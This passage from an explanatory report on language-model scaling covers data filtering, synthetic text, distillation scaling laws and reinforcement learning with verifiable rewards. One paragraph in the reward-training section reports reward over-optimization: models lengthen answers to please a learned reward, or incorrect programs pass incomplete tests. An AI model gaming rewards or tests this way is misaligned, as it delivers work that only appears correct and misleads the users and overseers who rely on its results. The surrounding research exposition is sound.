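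Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added worse text to the sample by mixing in extra web documents with their words shuffled. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal ones by eight to one, and that run had not yet levelled off. A shuffled sentence about Paris still has "France" and "capital" near each other, so a model can learn something from it. However, the model got worse at predicting the first word of a document, because it had no earlier words to show whether the text was shuffled.

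They argue that this happens because a large model can handle good and bad text separately, while a small one has to give up some of what it could learn from the good text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns several unrelated tasks. If the model has enough capacity for all of them, adding a useless task doesn't hurt its performance on the useful ones. Otherwise, it leaves out the tasks that contribute least to the total error, so it may learn a common but useless task instead of a rare but useful one.

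Text that is wrong is more of a problem than text that is merely messy. In another simple model, Mohri and colleagues assume that predictions follow the proportions of answers in similar training examples. Filtering then lowers the loss on a question by

−log(p + (1 − p) × w/r)

where p is the share of relevant examples that give the right answer, and w and r are the shares of wrong and right examples that the filter keeps. Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of the wrong examples and half of the right ones. If half of the relevant examples were right to begin with, filtering lowers the loss by 0.51, but if 90 percent were right, it lowers the loss by only 0.08. A filter that removes right and wrong examples equally has no effect. When the researchers searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects, those supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting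 it by more than ten to one. There was therefore little for a filter to correct, at least in those subjects.

The result is still far from a practical reason to stop filtering. For a one-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch with the 670-million-token sample, three epochs with 2 billion tokens, and ten epochs with 10 billion. It overtook sooner with larger models. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would need about 10³⁰ operations to overtake. By C = 6ND, that is enough to train a model with about 170 trillion parameters for four epochs, or one with 17 trillion parameters on 600 tokens per parameter. They estimate that the largest current pre-training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times fewer.

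Even this estimate may be too low. The filtered versions are smaller, so models train on them for many more epochs and depend more on protection against overfitting. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay only between 0.1 and 0.5, well below the best values that Kim's group found. The two groups used different training settings, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but stronger weight decay might well have helped models trained on the filtered text more than those trained on the unfiltered text.

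For now, strict filtering has little downside in English. The full DCLM-Baseline corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run as long as Llama 3.1's, at 15.6 trillion, would need only about four epochs, which is nearly as good as training on fresh text. But Patel and Han point out that developers train some models on up to 100 times more text than is compute-optimal, and looser filters make more sense as runs get longer. In languages with less text, the same conflict appears much earlier. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) favours strict filtering with repetition.

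This trade-off explains why a measured gain from better data may not last. At small scale, filtering a corpus appears to lower the constant in the scaling law. As compute grows, the filtered corpus runs out of new text and its loss curve flattens, while the curve for the larger corpus keeps falling. Ardalani and colleagues also found that the ranking of corpora often changes with scale. A forecaster can therefore use small runs to adapt a scaling law from one corpus to another only if both are large enough for the run being forecast.

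### Text written by models

Developers who run short of good text can have a language model write more. For nine of their corpora, Ardalani and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages as clear articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. They trained models on the rewritten text alone and on mixtures with 33 or 67 percent rewritten text. They report that mixtures consistently did better than either rewritten or natural text alone, and that the best proportion changed with scale.

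When text was rewritten as questions and answers, the fitted data exponent was 0.29, compared with 0.32 for natural text and about 0.34 for mixtures of the two. If these differences are real, the early advantage of rewritten text shrinks as training continues, and adding natural text prevents this. The exponents come from the same kind of fit as the doubtful deduplication result, so the ranking of the corpora is more reliable than the exponents themselves.

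Rewriting can help because it makes a badly written page easier to learn from. It can also add information, since the rewriting model was trained on far more text than the page it rewrites. Training on rewritten pages is therefore different from learning more from a fixed corpus, even if every original page came from that corpus. In this respect it resembles distillation, although the student trains only on the teacher's text and not on its probabilities.

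The main danger is that generated text leaves out rare things. Ardalani's group sampled each token only from the most likely ones, which together made up 95 percent of the probability. This avoids nonsense, but it also removes unusual words and facts. In the quantization model, if the generated text contains no examples of any skill rarer than rank m, a student trained only on this text never learns those skills. Its excess loss on human text then can't fall below about m^−a/a, however much text the teacher generates. If a third of the training text is human, this floor disappears, but the rare skills appear only a third as often as in ordinary text, so the student needs three times as many tokens to learn them.

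The loss gets worse if models keep learning from other models' output. Researchers call this *model collapse*, and *Repetition over Diversity* mentions it as a danger of synthetic training text, citing work by Shumailov and colleagues from 2024. It can happen even without any bias towards common words. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million documents, and a model that has learned all the frequencies perfectly writes a million new ones. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. If each later model trains only on the previous model's documents and writes another million, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 73 percent after five generations. No later model can then recover it from the generated text.

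Neither of the main studies of web text settles how much this matters in practice. Mohri's group used pages from before 2023, which probably contain little generated text, and expects the share to grow. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, although they note that AI companies use it widely. The example does suggest that developers can keep the rare fact available to each new model by including the original human documents in every generation's training text.

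## What happens when another model supplies the targets?

Premise 2 of the forecasting argument covers the training objective as well as the text. Researchers can test the premise's claim about the objective by keeping the text and changing only the targets, as in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities.

### A probability for every word

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words and is trained on the text "Dogs chase cats". After "Dogs chase", the ordinary target puts all the probability on "cats", while a teacher spreads it over the four words. If the student starts by giving each word a probability of 0.25, a training step changes its score for each word in proportion to that word's target probability minus 0.25. The teacher's probabilities here are invented.

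| Next word | Ordinary target | Teacher's target | Push from ordinary target | Push from teacher's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0.50 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| birds | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| cars | 0 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| sleep | 0 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

The ordinary target assigns "birds" the same zero probability as "sleep", although dogs do chase birds. A student trained on text alone can correct this only by training on other passages. It would need about 100 occurrences of the phrase to estimate a probability of 0.5 by counting, with a standard error of 0.05, whereas a good teacher supplies the estimate in one occurrence.

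The loss at each position has the same form for both kinds of target:

loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, where p(a) is the target probability and q(a) is the student's. With the ordinary target, every term but one is zero, which leaves the usual cross-entropy loss. Developers can also mix the two losses, with weight λ on the teacher's loss and 1 − λ on the ordinary one.

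Mixing the teacher's predictions with the real text limits the harm from a wrong teacher. Suppose the probabilities in the table are the true frequencies, but a worse teacher gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would have a loss of 1.196 on real text, compared with 1.165 for perfect predictions, and more text would not close the gap. With λ = 0.2, the best student's predictions are a weighted average of the true frequencies (0.8) and the teacher's probabilities (0.2), and its loss is 1.166.

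### Distillation on a fixed corpus

Kim and colleagues trained eight 300-million-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens and used the ensemble as a teacher. The eight models generated new text, and a single 300-million-parameter student trained on nine parts of this text to one part of the original.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best ordinary model with 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Estimated limit for one ordinary model of any size | 3.43 |
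| Ensemble of eight | 3.32 |
| Student of the ensemble, 300 million parameters | 3.36 |
| Student of a single 300-million-parameter model | 3.43 |

The ensemble's student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary model, and it beat 3.43, the estimated limit of ordinary training at any model size. No information came from outside the corpus, so that limit must be due to the training method rather than the text. However, the student processed about 33 billion tokens, ten times as many as an ordinary model of its size in these experiments.

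The last row is stranger, because that student's teacher was the same size and had a loss of 3.71. (Kim's group used settings that suit a member of an ensemble but make a single model worse. Their best single model worked about as well when used as the teacher.) The original text was essential. Students trained on equal amounts of real and generated text had a loss of 3.44, but those trained on generated text alone had a loss of 4.07, well above the teacher's.

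Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that could explain this. In the theory, a student that starts from new random weights and also learns its teacher's patterns acts like an ensemble of two models. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) supports the theory with a further test. Self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same size and design, brought no further gain when the researchers combined several of the resulting students in an ensemble. One would expect this if the two methods work in the same way.

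In these experiments, the student trains on text the teacher generates, so the text isn't strictly held fixed. Each generated token is sampled from the teacher's probabilities and follows a passage that may not be in the corpus. Some of the gain could come from this extra variety.

### Fresh and repeated text

Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, kept the text the same and changed the targets. They trained 135-million-parameter students on 4.2 billion tokens of educational web text, using either ordinary targets or the probabilities predicted by an existing 1.7-billion-parameter teacher. In some runs all the text was fresh, and in others the students read the same 262 million tokens 16 times.

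| Text | Weight decay | Loss with ordinary targets | Loss with teacher's targets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.1 | 3.154 | 3.137 | 0.017 |
| Repeated 16 times | 0.1 | 3.337 | 3.202 | 0.135 |
| Repeated 16 times | 1.0 | 3.230 | 3.169 | 0.061 |

With the usual weight decay, the gain from distillation is about eight times as large on repeated text as on fresh text. With stronger weight decay on the repeated text, the ratio falls to three and a half. The gain of 0.017 on fresh text is equivalent to only about 8 percent more tokens under the refitted Chinchilla constants, though those constants come from different text and models.

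This teacher was trained on far more text than the student, so some of the gain on repeated text probably comes from outside knowledge. Such knowledge can affect the results of Cai's experiments, which keep the text fixed. Kim's experiments exclude it but add new text. Both sets of experiments found a substantial gain when text was scarce.

A teacher can help a student more than the small gain on fresh text suggests. For the first 30 percent of training, Cai and colleagues also blended each pair of neighbouring tokens into one and trained the student to match the teacher's predictions on the blended input. This lowered the loss by a further 0.025. Without a teacher, the same blending raised the loss by 0.03. The teacher therefore holds useful information that its predictions on ordinary text don't convey. In 500-million-parameter students, with a different teacher and 10 billion fresh tokens,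 blending lowered the loss by 0.020 compared with ordinary distillation. Nobody has tested the method on much larger models.

### The distillation scaling law

Developers had disagreed about whether distillation improves pre-training at all. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, note that several families of small models benefited, while another team got worse models than with ordinary training. To find out when it helps, they trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text from C4, using up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, with no ordinary loss mixed in. Their law for the student's loss is

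L_S = L_T + M × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

where L_T is the teacher's loss on real text, N_S is the number of student parameters and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. The term in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a student with unlimited size and data ends at the teacher's loss. M describes how hard the teacher is to copy:

M = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁L′))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

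Here L′ is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are positive fitted constants. M rises as the teacher improves, and it changes from one power law to another when L_T/L′, the ratio of the teacher's loss to that of the ordinarily trained student, passes d₁.

The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss, L_T, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one trained briefly if their losses are equal.

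The law fits the measured losses to within about 1 percent, even when predicting stronger models from weaker ones. But 1 percent of a loss of 2.5 is 0.025, more than the whole gain from distillation in Cai's runs on fresh text. The equation also never predicts that a student will outperform its teacher, because M and the bracket are always positive, yet Busbridge's group observed some students that did. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the law describes one family of models and pre-training on existing text.

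### Why a better teacher can make a worse student

A better teacher lowers the first term of the law, L_T, but raises M. In an invented example, three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and the student's loss is higher than theirs by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. The student's loss is then 2.70, 2.60 and 2.65, so the middle teacher is best. The best teacher is the one for which a small improvement would widen the gap between student and teacher by as much as it lowers L_T.

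A student that is too small struggles to copy a strong teacher, and so does one with too little training. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Larger students do best with better teachers, and according to the survey, a longer training run can also change which teacher is best.

### Paying for the teacher

How distillation compares with ordinary training depends on how much of the teacher's compute is counted. Training a student with N_S parameters on D_S tokens takes about 6N_S D_S operations. Running a teacher with N_T parameters on those tokens takes 2N_T D_S, and training that teacher on D_T tokens takes 6N_T D_T.

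Consider a one-billion-parameter student trained on 20 billion tokens, with a seven-billion-parameter teacher trained on 140 billion.

| Cost | Operations | Relative to training the student |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Running the teacher | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 |
| Training the teacher | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 49 |

With the same total compute, the developer could train the student on about one trillion tokens of ordinary text, if that much text were available.

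Busbridge and colleagues used their law to find the best teacher and training length for a given compute budget. When the budget had to cover the teacher's training, ordinary training always gave a better student. If the teacher already exists, or its training compute is spread over many students, distillation gives a better student up to some amount of student training, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training matches even best-case distillation and beats distillation from a badly chosen teacher.

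### Weaker and stronger teachers

Busbridge's law describes students that learn only from the teacher. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) mixed the teacher's targets with ordinary ones. They paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers, tried six mixing weights for each, and trained the student on 50 billion tokens of educational web text without repetition. For five of the teachers, the table shows the student's improvement over ordinary training.

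| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's tokens | Perplexity on the same kind of text | Perplexity on other text | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 30 billion | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion | 30 billion | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

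The teacher in the second row had the same size and training budget as the student, and still helped. It was trained on a different random sample of the corpus, so it could pass on some information about text that wasn't in the student's training data. A 1 percent improvement in perplexity lowers the loss by only 0.01.

The best weight for the teacher's targets was usually 0.2 for the weakest teachers and 0.8 for the strongest. This fits the four-word example, in which ordinary targets corrected most of a bad teacher's error. But Lu and Liu chose the best of the six weights separately for each measure, which inflates small gains, especially on the noisy task scores. The largest gain in task accuracy was 4.3 percent over the student's baseline of about 40 percent, or less than two percentage points.

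The teachers in the third and fourth rows had nearly the same perplexity, 10.2 and 10.0, so comparing them tests Busbridge's claim that only the teacher's loss matters. They improved the student almost equally on text like the training text, but on other text the smaller teacher, which had trained for longer, was clearly better. The claim therefore seems to hold for loss on the training distribution but not for how well the student generalizes. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student's gain on other text peaked at 8.9 percent when the teacher had trained on 100 billion tokens and fell to 7.2 percent at 300 billion.

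*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a later stage of training, where the student learns from the teacher's evaluation of text the student wrote, has a similar limit on how strong a teacher can usefully be.

### Speed, exponent or limit

*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves that, for a class of simple models including linear and logistic regression, a perfect teacher changes only the speed of learning. Training on labels and training on the teacher's predictions lead to the same solution, and in both cases the parameter error eventually shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps. Distillation has a smaller constant because the teacher's averages replace noisy individual labels, so on a log-log plot its error curve eventually runs below and parallel to the curve for training on labels.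 If random labels cause three quarters of the noise in each update, the distilled student needs only a quarter as many steps to reach the same error.

Xie and colleagues also tested this idea on language models. They sorted C4 text by how uncertain a GPT-2 model's next-token predictions were, then trained smaller GPT-2 students on each part. Distillation reached a given loss in fewer steps on every part and saved the most steps on the least predictable text, as the theory predicts. The proofs don't cover deep networks that overfit a small corpus, the setting in which Kim's student passed the limit of ordinary training.

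None of the studies in this section gives good evidence that distillation makes a language model's loss fall with a steeper exponent. Busbridge's law has separate exponents for student size and data, but they describe the distance to the teacher's loss, so they aren't directly comparable with Chinchilla's. Outside language, *Rec-Distill* (2026) found that distillation improved recommendation models of every size but barely changed the trend with size.

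How distillation changes the lowest loss a model can reach depends on the supply of text. On a fixed corpus, distillation can take a model below the limit of ordinary training. With unlimited fresh text, a student that learns only from one fixed teacher eventually stops improving near that teacher's loss, while an ordinarily trained model of the same size can keep improving until its own size limits it. Distillation still helped Lu and Liu's student after about 29 fresh tokens per parameter, so the gain can persist when data is plentiful. But Busbridge's results imply that it eventually disappears or reverses if training continues.

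Premise 2 holds for a change of targets because the ordinary scaling law has no term for the teacher, so it can't predict these gains. A forecaster who knows the teacher's loss can use Busbridge's law instead, at least for similar models and text.

A developer training its largest model yet may have only weaker teachers, which is a further problem for forecasting the most capable models. Lu and Liu tested this at small scale with an 8-billion-parameter student and a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher, each trained on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity got 0.6 percent worse on text like the training data, but it improved by 4.8 percent on other text, and task accuracy improved by 1.8 percent. A forecaster who tracked only the loss on the training distribution would have concluded that the weaker teacher made the student worse.

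## What happens when reward replaces next-token prediction?

In distillation, a student model still gets a target for every token, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a whole attempt at a problem and gets a single score for it. The ordinary scaling law has no term for this kind of training, so researchers have started fitting new curves.

### From problem to update

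Training starts with a model that can already solve some problems, and with problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks with tests. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The developer draws a batch of problems, such as "What is 17 × 24?"
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, which differ because it samples its tokens at random.
3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 408, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
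4. The training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

One common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt at a problem with the other attempts at that problem. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The table shows the advantages for 16 attempts.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
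|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

The update resembles ordinary next-token training, with the model's own attempt as the text and the advantage as a weight. A positive weight makes every token in the attempt more likely, and a negative weight makes them all less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. It learns most from problems it solves about half the time.

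The score doesn't show which step of an attempt was right or wrong. As *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) explains, a developer can use another model to score the intermediate steps, but running that model takes extra compute.

Before automatic checks became common, developers often used a learned reward, which comes from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Gao and colleagues (2022) found that as training kept raising this reward, the quality it was supposed to measure rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimization. For example, if a reward model slightly overrates long answers, training may first improve the answers and then mostly lengthen them. Automatic checks are harder to exploit, but they can still reward a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, or an incorrect program that passes incomplete tests.

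### Why the loss law doesn't carry over

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, so unlike in pre-training, the text changes as the model improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) adds that cross-entropy has a clear meaning in information theory, whereas developers often design rewards ad hoc. A reward may therefore not rise smoothly as a model learns.

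Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied small game-playing agents rather than language models. The average game score was hard to extrapolate, so they compared the agents' scores on the same game levels and turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. The rating rose by about 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute therefore wins about four comparisons in five. The trend held at up to 100 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. But in one game, the best model size shrank as compute grew over part of the range, and the researchers doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

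A scored attempt also contains much less information than a page of text. If a model's loss is 2 nats per token on a 400-word page, or about 560 tokens, the page contains about 1,600 bits of information that the model did not predict. A right-or-wrong score contains at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds one time in a hundred. This exaggerates the difference, because most of the 1,600 bits reflect the unpredictability of text and teach the model nothing general, but the gap is still large. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that reward training provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than next-token prediction.

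### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published study of how reward training scales, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At each step of a typical run, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt. Every 100 steps, they measured its success rate on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training.

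A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The table uses invented values of 30 percent for R₀, 60 percent for A, 4,000 GPU-hours for C_mid and 2 for B.

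| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.8% | – |
| 2,000 | 36.0% | 4.2 points |
| 4,000 | 45.0% | 9.0 points |
| 8,000 | 54.0% | 9.0 points |
| 16,000 | 58.2% | 4.2 points |
| 32,000 | 59.5% | 1.3 points |

Near the top of the curve, the distance to the ceiling falls roughly as C to the power −B, so this part is a power law with a limit, much like the curve for pre-training loss.

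In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the success rate up to 100,000. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict its success rate up to 45,000. When they repeated a shorter run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

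The study also tested which choices raise the ceiling and which only help the model approach it faster.

| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (Scout) | Much higher | Beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reward-training compute |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
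| More precise arithmetic in the output layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe, little change in the final one | Small gain in the final recipe |
| Newer formula for the update | Much higher in an early recipe, little change in the final one | Faster |
| Generating attempts continuously instead of in separate rounds | Little change | Much faster |
| More attempts per problem but fewer problems | Little change | Little change |

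Some changes that raised the ceiling of a poor recipe made little difference to a good one. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole training setup, not only on the base model. Some recipes that looked better at small scale had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared only short runs could choose the wrong one.

These predictions extrapolate less far than those for pre-training. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from smaller models that used up to 10,000 times less compute, whereas Khatri and colleagues used the first part of a run to predict the rest, a two- to threefold extrapolation. They state that their equation assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. In their experiments, more compute also meant repeating the same problems, so part of the flattening may come from running out of useful ones.

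Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the curve on other kinds of tasks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, and continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. An S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the first 200 steps about equally well. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code followed the S-shaped curve and levelled off. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less so for coding and planning tests. Short runs therefore can't establish where the ceiling is, or even whether a model is close to it.

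### What OpenAI's charts suggest

OpenAI published two charts with o1, its first reasoning model. One showed how the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with reward-training compute, and the other how it rose with inference compute. A later chart added o3, the next model. Ord estimated the slopes from these charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

| What increased | Increase in compute | AIME score |
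|---|---|---|
| o1's inference compute | 100 times | About 20% to 80% |
| o1's reward training | 100 times | About 33% to 66% |
| Reward training, from early o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | About 26% to 88% |

Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times more reward-training compute, but only 100 times more inference compute. The 10,000 is rounded up. Assuming a straight line, the factor is about 4,300 from the second row and about 7,400 from the third, both still far more than 100.

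The first increases in reward training added little to total training compute because they started from a very small base. In Ord's example, if reward training rises from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 10 percent, the total rises by only about 9 percent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reward training raises the total 5.5 times. Writing in November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the compute for further increases became too expensive.

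Khatri's curves are much steeper. With a B of 2, close to the fitted value for their best recipe, a model goes from 20 to 80 percent of its possible gain with four times the compute. The same rise would take 10,000 times the compute if B were about 0.3. The two sets of results measure different things, though. Khatri's runs started with a model that had already learned the format of the task, and the fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours. The runs also used a fixed set of problems and levelled off at a success rate of about 61 percent. OpenAI's charts cover a much wider range of compute and two different models, and OpenAI did not disclose what else changed. A gradual trend over several generations of models could consist of many steep curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last.

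Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects that there is little data on reward-training compute. The training curves come from one company and one competition, and the original o1 charts had no numbers on their compute axes. Ord found some support in other tests, where o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. But he had to assume that GPT-5 used ten times as much reward training as o3.

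Whether the shallow slope will last depends on its cause. The small amount of information in each score can't explain the slope alone, because if reward training always needed 10,000 times more compute than pre-training for the same gain, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic chart but keep the same slope.

Longer attempts are a better explanation. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves its slope against the logarithm of compute. Developers could improve the slope by limiting the length of attempts. They could also add new problems, since a model trained repeatedly on a small set may improve on those problems without improving much on the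 test.

### Better training or longer reasoning?

Reward training also teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning, which requires more inference compute per answer. Ord tried to separate this effect by comparing two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and an earlier version known informally as Sonnet 3.6. He measured how far Sonnet 3.6 fell below Sonnet 3.7's trend at the same number of tokens. He attributed that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

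| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long, so each answer cost up to 30 times as much to produce.

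Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, whose data Ord used, had attributed about half of the improvement to training by comparing Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7 when its separate reasoning mode was switched off. But even with that mode off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much reasoning in its answers as Sonnet 3.6, which made the effect of training look larger. Ord's method corrects for this. Both analyses assume that Sonnet 3.7 was built from Sonnet 3.6, which Anthropic has not confirmed. If Sonnet 3.7 had a better base model, reward training accounts for even less of the improvement at a fixed length.

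A more basic difficulty is that the two gains depend on each other. Suppose Sonnet 3.6 would not have improved at all from reasoning 30 times as long. Then the longer reasoning helped only because of the training, and one could credit training with all 34 points on MATH. Ord's split still helps estimate costs, because it shows how much of the improvement a user loses by keeping answers short, but it doesn't show how much the model would have improved without reward training.

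Epoch AI also argues that the higher cost may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Using 30 times as many tokens costs no more than before if the price per token falls to a thirtieth, or if a newer model needs only a thirtieth as many tokens. But anyone who wants the best performance available at the time still has to pay for the longer reasoning.

### New abilities or old ones?

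Another way to use inference compute is to let a model try a problem many times. Researchers measure the results with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each problem on a test in 5 percent of its attempts. After reward training, it solves 60 percent of the problems nine times in ten and never solves the others.

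| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

A model trained with reward is far more useful than its base model to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The base models could already produce the solutions that the reward-trained models gave. The paper concludes that reward training makes existing abilities more reliable but does not extend them, whereas distillation can add new ones from the teacher.

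One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting any given problem right. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in some of the base models' successful attempts, which partly answers the objection. But according to Cheng and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that counting only attempts with correct reasoning can change the comparison.

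Others replied that the training runs were too short. According to Khatri and colleagues, the 2025 study ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, in which the developer controls the order or difficulty of the problems.

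In 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that reward training sometimes reduced and sometimes increased the number of problems a model solved within 1,024 attempts. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had reported, a higher success rate on one attempt but fewer problems solved in 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, reward training on mathematics raised the success rate on one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set also reversed the direction of the change on a coding test.

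Cheng and colleagues then classified the strategies the model used in 16 attempts at each question, before and after training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is only weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

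The same researchers prove, for a simplified model, that reward training can increase or reduce the number of problems solved without creating any new strategies. The result depends mostly on problems that the base model solves about once in N attempts, where N is the number of attempts allowed. The model solves more problems if training makes the successful strategies for these problems more common, and fewer if it makes them rarer.

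Chess lets researchers study the effects of reward training more closely, because they can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on records of human games, then on examples of written-out move sequences, and finally with rewards for solving chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reward training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three choices, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often than on easy ones. These results help explain why single-attempt scores rose steadily while the larger models' scores with 16 attempts hardly changed.

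Whether such a move counts as a new ability depends partly on how ability is defined. If a model has an ability only when it can find the solution within a realistic number of attempts, then reward training on mathematics did extend what Cheng's model could do on BoxNet. A looser definition, which counts any solution the model could possibly write, is less useful. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible sequence of tokens, so under that definition a base model can already write any solution and no training could add an ability.

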